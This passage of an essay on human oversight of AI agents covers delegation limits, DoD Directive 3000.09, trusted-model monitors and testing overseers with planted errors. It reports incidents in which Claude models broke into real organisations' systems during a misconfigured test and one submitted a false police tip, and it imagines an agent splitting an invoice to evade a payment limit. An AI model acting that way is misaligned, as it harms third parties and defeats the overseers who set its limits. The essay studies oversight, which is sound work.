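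To illustrate the second premise, suppose a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias. A hidden setting connects the alias to either A or service B, and everything the agent can read is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from its log which service it changed. An authenticated identity check can determine this without a person carrying it out. The first four steps therefore establish that outside information is needed, but not that people are.

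The fifth premise rests on the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Li and colleagues imagine a system that simulates another program and switches goals if that program stops. Anyone who could certify every such system could also solve the halting problem. Their proof is sound, but it covers every system in a broad class over unlimited time. A company that wants to know whether its own payment agent will behave correctly for a few days faces an easier problem.

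That leaves the sixth premise to support the conclusion. It is a claim about authority, which Li and colleagues treat separately from the mathematics. The premise seems right, but it makes the conclusion less surprising than the title suggests, because the argument covers only systems that serve human purposes. It also does not show that the people who set the goal will set it well.

The paper is more immediately useful on how often to check. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. To keep that figure at or above a target τ, the longest stretch between checks is:

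*L*\* = ln τ ÷ ln *p*, rounded down

With *p* at 95%, the system can take up to 13 steps between checks if the target is 50%, but only two if the target is 90%. Risk still builds up over a long task. If a 100-step task has a check at least every 13 steps, and each check corrects 99% of the errors it meets, the chance that at least one check lets an error through could be as high as 3.8%. The company also has to measure *p* for its own agent, and should check before any irreversible action regardless of the formula.

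### A case nobody foresaw

Suppose the government imposes sanctions on one of the approved suppliers on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent pays it $400. The payment is within every limit but illegal. The finance director set the limits a month earlier to contain errors and fraud and wasn't thinking about sanctions, so it is hard to see how the director exercised judgment about this payment.

The concept of meaningful human control helps explain what went wrong. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, which Baum and colleagues adopt. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. Neither condition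 requires a person to approve every action.

The payment agent may satisfy tracing if the finance director understands it well. But it fails tracking, because the company gained a decisive reason not to pay on Tuesday and the agent carried on as before. An agent that split a $1,500 invoice into three payments of $500 would also fail tracking, because it would defeat the purpose of the limit while obeying it.

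An agenda that gives reasons as well as rules should cope better. If it includes staying within the law, a capable agent that learns of the sanctions might stop by itself, but only if it recognises that the news matters. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models handled neatly written moral dilemmas well but struggled to pick out the relevant facts from many other details. A trigger for unfamiliar cases has the same weakness, because a $400 payment to a regular supplier looks familiar.

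Baum and colleagues nevertheless hold that people remain answerable for harm they could not have foreseen. In their view, the finance director must explain the payment but is not necessarily to blame for it. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid in the situation itself. The reply is that the director had an earlier opportunity, when choosing precautions against this type of harm. That reply is persuasive about who owes the explanation, but owing one does not mean that the director decided to make the payment.

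A rule set last month therefore reflects a person's judgment only as far as the reasons behind it still apply. Where they don't, at most the rule still reflects the earlier decision about how much harm to risk. That may be enough for misdirected payments, which the company can cap and often recover, but it is much less satisfactory when an unforeseen case could kill someone.

### Directive 3000.09

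The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that the people who command or operate weapons with autonomous functions be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

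The directive spreads human judgment over four stages:

| Stage | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Design | The weapon keeps to a time and an area that match the commander's intentions; if it cannot, it ends the engagement or asks the operator for more input |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy that adapts, with analysis of unexpected behaviour and new tests after changes |
| Authorisation | Three senior officials approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three again before anyone fields it |
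| Deployment | Trained operators and commanders use the weapon as designed, tested and approved, and in accordance with the law of war |

A weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. Neither the NIST core nor the EU AI Act is as specific about which offices must give approval and when.

Some weapons that operators supervise are exempt from the senior approvals, including those that defend bases and crewed vessels against sudden or mass attacks by engaging objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities at all.

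The main difficulty is that "appropriate" has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clearing up the ambiguity when it revised the directive.

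Some critics of autonomous weapons want a person to control each attack. Their case is strong when the lawfulness of an attack depends on facts that change by the minute, such as whether soldiers are surrendering or civilians have entered the area. A commander who approved a type of target last month cannot have weighed those facts. But a ship's crew may be unable to assess every missile in a mass attack, and waiting to do so could kill them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a missile over open sea raises few of the questions that a vehicle in a town does.

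Just Security gives a harder example. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to strike a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. The directive's limits on time and area might not help, since the drones could still be within both. But the commander's judgment was about a formation that no longer exists. The safest rule would be to end the authority to attack once the formation breaks up.

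The directive's 2023 wording may soon change, if it hasn't already. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Just Security describes a presidential memorandum with that aim, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, now passed, to review and update Directive 3000.09.

In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Arms Control Association reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has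 set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Monitors that watch for people

Software can monitor an agent on a person's behalf, checking every action at the agent's own speed and at any hour. A monitor that compared each payee with the current sanctions list would have stopped Wednesday's payment, because the list contained a fact that was missing from the agent's instructions. Li and colleagues also point to experiments in which a weaker but trusted model, with a limited number of human audits, made it safer to use a stronger, untrusted model.

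A monitor still depends on somebody's choices. Suppose the company's monitor blocks any invoice above twice the supplier's usual amount. If the finance director lowered the threshold to 1.2 times, the monitor would block many legitimate invoices, and staff might start releasing them unread. A threshold of five times would let through a bill that a fraudster had tripled. Somebody also has to choose which records the monitor checks, because if it checks only the agent's log, it will miss anything the log leaves out.

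Monitors may share the agent's weaknesses in other ways. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that one flaw in an AI model can affect every agent an organisation has built on it. The flaw would presumably also affect a monitor built on that model. The playbook therefore advises against relying solely on AI-based oversight for any critical boundary. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) combines fixed rules for explicit prohibitions with a language model for ambiguous cases. This division is sensible, but the paper only illustrates it with an email agent and does not test it.

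A second monitor could watch the first, but someone would have to set that one up too, so the judgment has to come from whoever chooses the monitor's rules and checks its mistakes. This is an improvement in one respect, because the finance director has weeks to choose a threshold and can consult a fraud specialist, whereas nobody could review a payment in the fraction of a second before it goes through. But if the director accepts the vendor's default settings and never looks at what the monitor missed, automation has only hidden the lack of judgment.

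### A delegation record

Cheng and colleagues observe that NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act "do not prescribe a unified runtime model" for agents whose autonomy grows. They propose extending an agent's authority in stages as it proves reliable. That requires a clear account of what authority the agent has at any moment and who gave it.

An extension to the frameworks would require a delegation record for each type of decision that a system makes alone. The record would state who authorised which decisions, the limits of that authority, when it expires, and what event would end it. The World Economic Forum's playbook already contains a similar document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which is a written authorisation for one agent system in one workflow. Its seven sections run from the agent's identity to the final sign-offs.

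| Delegation record | Entry for the payment agent | Closest part of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | The finance director, by name | Accountable owners and sign-offs |
| Which decisions | Paying invoices that match an order | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions |
| Within what limits | $500 a payment, $10,000 in any 24 hours, no new payees | Limits on authority, which may include spending caps |
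| Until when | 31 March, unless the director renews it | Frequency of review |
| What ends it | A new model inside the agent, a failed sanctions check, or the director's departure | Triggers for re-authorisation |

The profile covers more than the record does, including test evidence, technical controls and incidents, and it requires new evidence before anyone expands an agent's authority. The World Economic Forum also has a useful rule that an agent directing other agents may not pass on authority it does not have. If the payment agent asks a purchasing agent with a $5,000 limit to pay a bill, the payment agent's $500 limit still applies.

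Under the extension, the agent's authority would lapse on the date in the record, and the bank would refuse further payments until the director renewed that authority. With only a review date, an agent can keep running if nobody holds the review. If an agent keeps a hospital's power on, a sudden lapse could be dangerous, so its record would need a safe fallback, such as handing over to a staffed control room. The record should also include the reason for each limit, so that a reviewer can tell when the reason no longer applies.

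Wang, who helped develop the profile, makes the same complaint about it as about the EU AI Act and the NIST framework. The complaint also applies to a delegation record, which can show that the finance director authorised payments to approved suppliers until March, but somebody still has to notice the sanctions on Tuesday.

Records could also become a burden. A company with hundreds of agents might ask its managers to renew thousands of delegations, and the managers might approve them as carelessly as tired engineers approve commands. The company could avoid most of this burden by grouping similar low-risk decisions and keeping separate records only for those that could do serious harm. If the managers still have too many records to read, the company has delegated more decisions than it can govern.

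## Measuring whether judgment is being exercised

Signatures and logged approvals don't show whether anyone exercised judgment. A manager who renews a delegation without reading it leaves the same signature as one who spent an hour on it. If a night-shift log reads "02:14, delete volume 14, approved", the engineer may have checked what was on the volume or may have approved the deletion without looking. At Cigna, doctors signed every batch of refusals but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

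To find out whether overseers exercise judgment, an organisation has to measure how many of the system's errors they catch. NIST's Measure function doesn't cover this, though it does cover how a system behaves in operation and how quickly people respond when it fails.

### What practitioners find hard to monitor

NIST has since looked at monitoring in more detail. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 200 participants from government, industry and research. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

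| Category | What it checks | Example from the night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of repairs that fix the fault |
| Operational | Whether service is consistent across the infrastructure | Nights when the agent was unavailable |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its output is good | Whether engineers understand the agent's requests |
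| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Attempts to slip instructions into the fault logs |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Access to customer records |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Effects on engineers' jobs across the industry |

Rao and colleagues list five gaps under human factors. Researchers know too little about feedback loops between people and AI systems, what users intend, how they behave and who they are. They also make too little use of the usage data they already have. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

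Most of this is about users. An organisation could close all five gaps and still not know whether its overseers catch errors. A barrier listed under functionality is more relevant to overseers: organisations often lack a reliable reference for deciding whether an output was correct. Without one, they cannot count the errors an overseer missed.

The report also describes how, as a company rapidly adds users and sites, the people monitoring the system may not keep up with its speed and complexity. Workshop participants wanted to know how human checks should fit with language models that judge other models' outputs. The report does not answer this question because its purpose was to document problems.

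### Override rate and response time

In Singapore's framework, IMDA advises organisations to audit human oversight regularly using two indicators. One is the override rate, the share of reviewed actions the overseer rejects or changes. A low rate may mean people are approving everything. The other is response time, since very quick answers may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" overseers, whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

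Both indicators are cheap, because the approval software already has the data. But the override rate does not distinguish good overseers from bad ones. Suppose two overseers each review 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions rejected | 90 | 10 |
| Sound actions rejected | 10 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong actions let through | 10 | 90 |

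Overseer B has the same override rate but lets through nine times as many wrong actions. The rate also depends on how often the agent errs. If a new version makes only 10 errors in 10,000 actions, a perfect overseer's override rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a manager might mistake the drop for carelessness.

Average response times can mislead in a similar way. One engineer might spend 30 seconds on each of 100 requests, while another spends 5 seconds on each of 90 routine restarts and 255 seconds on each of 10 deletions. Both average 30 seconds, but the engineer who studies the deletions is probably doing the better job. Recording times separately for each type of action would help, but a request can also stay open for four minutes because the engineer has stepped away.

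The search for outliers could even single out the wrong person. If nine engineers approve everything and only the tenth reads the requests, the tenth is the outlier.

These indicators are better evidence that judgment was absent than that it was present. An average review time as short as Cigna's should trigger an investigation, but investigators should not close a case just because the figures look reassuring.

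A company could also have a second person recheck a sample of approvals, but this works poorly when errors are rare. Overseer B approved 9,900 actions, 90 of them wrong, so a random sample of 100 has about a 40% chance of containing no wrong actions. The chance is about 90% for Overseer A. Finding no errors in a sample that size would therefore be weak evidence that either overseer was careful.

### Planted errors

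A more direct test is to plant errors. The hypothetical company might occasionally send the engineer a fake request to delete a volume of "old logs" that, according to the storage system, holds last week's customer orders. A refusal counts as a hit and an approval as a miss. If nobody answers, the company learns something about the time available but nothing about the engineer's judgment.

Two rates describe an overseer's performance:

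hit rate = wrong actions refused ÷ all wrong actions

false-alarm rate = sound actions refused ÷ all sound actions

Overseer A has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, while Overseer B's rates are 10% and about 0.9%. The company needs both rates because an overseer who refused everything would have a perfect hit rate but make the agent useless. It can estimate the hit rate from planted errors and the false-alarm rate by checking the refusals, which are usually few.

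Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was a test of this kind. The group's hit rate was the 13.6% who refused the dangerous command, a figure the usual permission log would not have shown.

The main difficulty is the number of tests. If an overseer misses a share *m* of planted errors, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*) to the power *n*. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is therefore:

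*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 planted errors this comes to 9.5%, so an engineer who catches all 30 may still be missing almost one error in ten. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the engineer would have to catch all of 299 planted errors. At one planted error a week, 30 tests take about seven months and 299 take nearly six years. The calculation also makes two doubtful assumptions: that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and that the engineer stays equally attentive throughout.

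### How airports do it

Airports have used planted errors for years. In a technique called threat image projection, software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A security screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Many countries require the technique, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). In the EU, screeners who score below a threshold must have extra training.

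Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to measure a screener's performance reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than from chance.

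| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Planted images needed per screener |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 |
| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about an individual | 214 |
| 0.9 | The preferred level for decisions about an individual | 481 |

These are averages over eight half-year periods. A screener typically saw about 345 planted images in half a year, enough to support some decisions about individuals. An engineer who gets one planted deletion a week would see 26 in the same period. The company should therefore use the results to judge its oversight arrangement as a whole, not to discipline or reward individual engineers.

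Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those who did better on planted images did better in the covert tests, so the scores reflect some ability to detect real items. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a planted-error score probably overstates performance.

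One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that about a third of those at one airport looked unrealistic. Screeners may also come to recognise images they have seen before. Hit rates at the European airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes no longer separates good screeners from poor ones.

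The airport's data did not include a usable false-alarm rate. The system counted every bag that screeners rejected, including those with too much liquid, so nobody could tell which rejections were mistakes. The company should record why an engineer refuses a request to avoid the same problem.

Planted threats may also improve performance. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Projection makes threats appear more often and gives screeners prompt feedback. An engineer who would otherwise see one bad deletion a year might benefit in the same way.

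### Surveillance, gaming and live systems

Staff may reasonably dislike software that times their decisions and secretly tests them. At some airports, scores on such tests affect rewards and penalties. The company can reduce the intrusion by telling engineers that it plants errors, reporting only team results, and keeping those results out of pay decisions. Team results could hide one engineer who approves everything, but 26 tests are too few to identify that engineer fairly.

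People can also game targets. Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If managers want a 1% override rate, an engineer can meet it by refusing one harmless restart in every hundred. Planted errors are harder to game when both rates count, but engineers may notice that fake requests arrive only on quiet nights and warn each other, so the company would have to vary the timing and content.

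The most serious objection is that a planted error could become a real one. A projected gun cannot hurt anybody, but an approved deletion could destroy data if the fake request reached the live storage system. Testers would need to verify that the test is isolated, because they can be wrong about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which the evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

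A planted deletion should therefore name a dummy volume, so that a command that escapes the test deletes nothing valuable. The company should also suspend the tests during real incidents, when a fake request would take up time the engineer needs. An engineer could also come to treat every suspicious request as a test. Buser and colleagues note a similar risk for screeners who meet threats only as planted images, and who may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contains no planted image.

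If a company can't isolate the tests, it can replay old cases on a separate system. Engineers will know they are being tested and will probably pay more attention than usual, so a good result would be only mildly reassuring, though a poor one would be alarming.

### Logging duties and records of judgment

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, these logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use. The draft went out for comment in May 2026 and may still change.

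Two details would be useful for the night shift. Where harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure the logs are kept long enough for people to identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, which could cover a request that nobody answered.

But the duties mainly concern the system. The draft describes traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. In the table of contents, the only heading for people involved in review is under remote biometric identification. A provider could probably log everything required about a deletion while keeping almost no record of the engineer's decision.

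A record of judgment would add what the overseer saw, for how long, and which alternatives were open:

| | Ordinary log | Record of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Engineer approved deletion of volume 14 at 02:14 | The same, with the engineer's reason |
| What the engineer saw | Not recorded | The agent's summary and the file list, but no backup date |
| For how long | Not recorded | Request open for six minutes, file list for 40 seconds |
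| Alternatives open | Not recorded | Refuse, add temporary storage, or call a second engineer |
| Working conditions | Not recorded | Fourth request in ten minutes, seventh hour on call |

The software that displays the request should create this record, so that the record does not depend on the agent's own account. The record cannot prove that the engineer was thinking, but it can help explain a mistake. Gaube and colleagues identify three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. If the file list never appeared, the company should fix the screen. If the engineer opened the list but misunderstood it, training would make more sense.

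### Recorded but not noticed

A complete record is of little use until somebody looks at it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in their own records, where it had been labelled as spam and had never reached investigators.

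Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The record had existed for 81 days by then. The harm was small, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases the company has found as minimal. But if the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent those weeks following it.

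There was a similar delay in the security tests, where one of the four break-ins took place in January 2026 but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the set that contained this break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 150,000 hours, or roughly 85 working years.

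At that scale, the company can't read every transcript, so it has to know how well its automated search works. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a little like catching four planted errors. By the formula above, a search that finds all four could still miss about half of all incidents. The comparison is rough because the four incidents were similar to one another, but it suggests also testing the search by planting known incidents among the transcripts.

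### Who takes the blame

Records also influence who takes responsibility after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. The term describes cases in which people blame someone who had little control over what the system did. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system's reputation, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

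An ordinary approval log makes it easy to blame the person who approved an action. If volume 14 turns out to have held customer records, the company can point to the engineer's name next to "approved". A record of judgment might show that the agent described the files as old logs, that the screen left out the date of the last backup, and that three other requests had arrived in the previous ten minutes. Those details would make it much harder to blame the loss on one person's carelessness.

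The same record could also count against the engineer. If a clear warning stayed on the screen for six minutes and the engineer had every opportunity to refuse, the engineer probably deserves some of the blame. That is acceptable, because the record is meant to match responsibility to control.

However, a company that logs every second of the engineer's attention, but not who set the workload or chose the ten-second countdown, will have plenty of evidence against the engineer and none against the managers. The record should therefore include those decisions and the names of the people who made them, and the engineer should be able to see it and add to it.

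### Adding measurement to the template

Gaube and colleagues offer a practical place to put these requirements. Their template for documenting oversight covers the task the AI system performs, the people and technology overseeing it, and the process by which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. An organisation fills in the process separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. An extension to the frameworks could require the template and add measurements to it:

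| Part of the template | What it already covers | What the extension would add |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight task | Goals and measurable results, such as fewer errors | Hit rate and false-alarm rate, with the number of tests behind each |
| Monitoring | Signals, their interpretation and how often people check | The longest acceptable delay between an action and somebody noticing a problem |
| Decision | Decision rules and a record of the reasons | What the overseer saw, for how long, and the alternatives |
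| Oversight organisation | Procedures, audit protocols and incident logs | An audit by someone outside the team, and reports of wrong approvals |

The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. This is encouraging, but the added measurements still matter because the trials tested only whether the template helped people think through an arrangement, not whether oversight then caught more errors.

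The auditor should use the results to check the risk assessment. If engineers catch only half of the planted deletions, not the nine in ten the provider assumed, the estimated risk rises from one lost volume in 10,000 nights to one in 2,000. The auditor should then require a new assessment. If only a few tests have been run, the auditor should use the lower end of the plausible range for the hit rate.

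Incident reporting needs the most outside help. Rao and colleagues found that existing databases use different criteria, that people are unsure where to report problems, and that companies have little incentive to report them. A framework could require a report whenever an overseer approves a seriously wrong action, even if luck or a backup prevents the harm. The report would include the record of judgment and how long someone took to notice the error. Companies will be reluctant to hand over evidence that a court might use against them, and those that measure their overseers most carefully would have the most to fear. A regulator may therefore have to promise not to penalise prompt reports of near misses.
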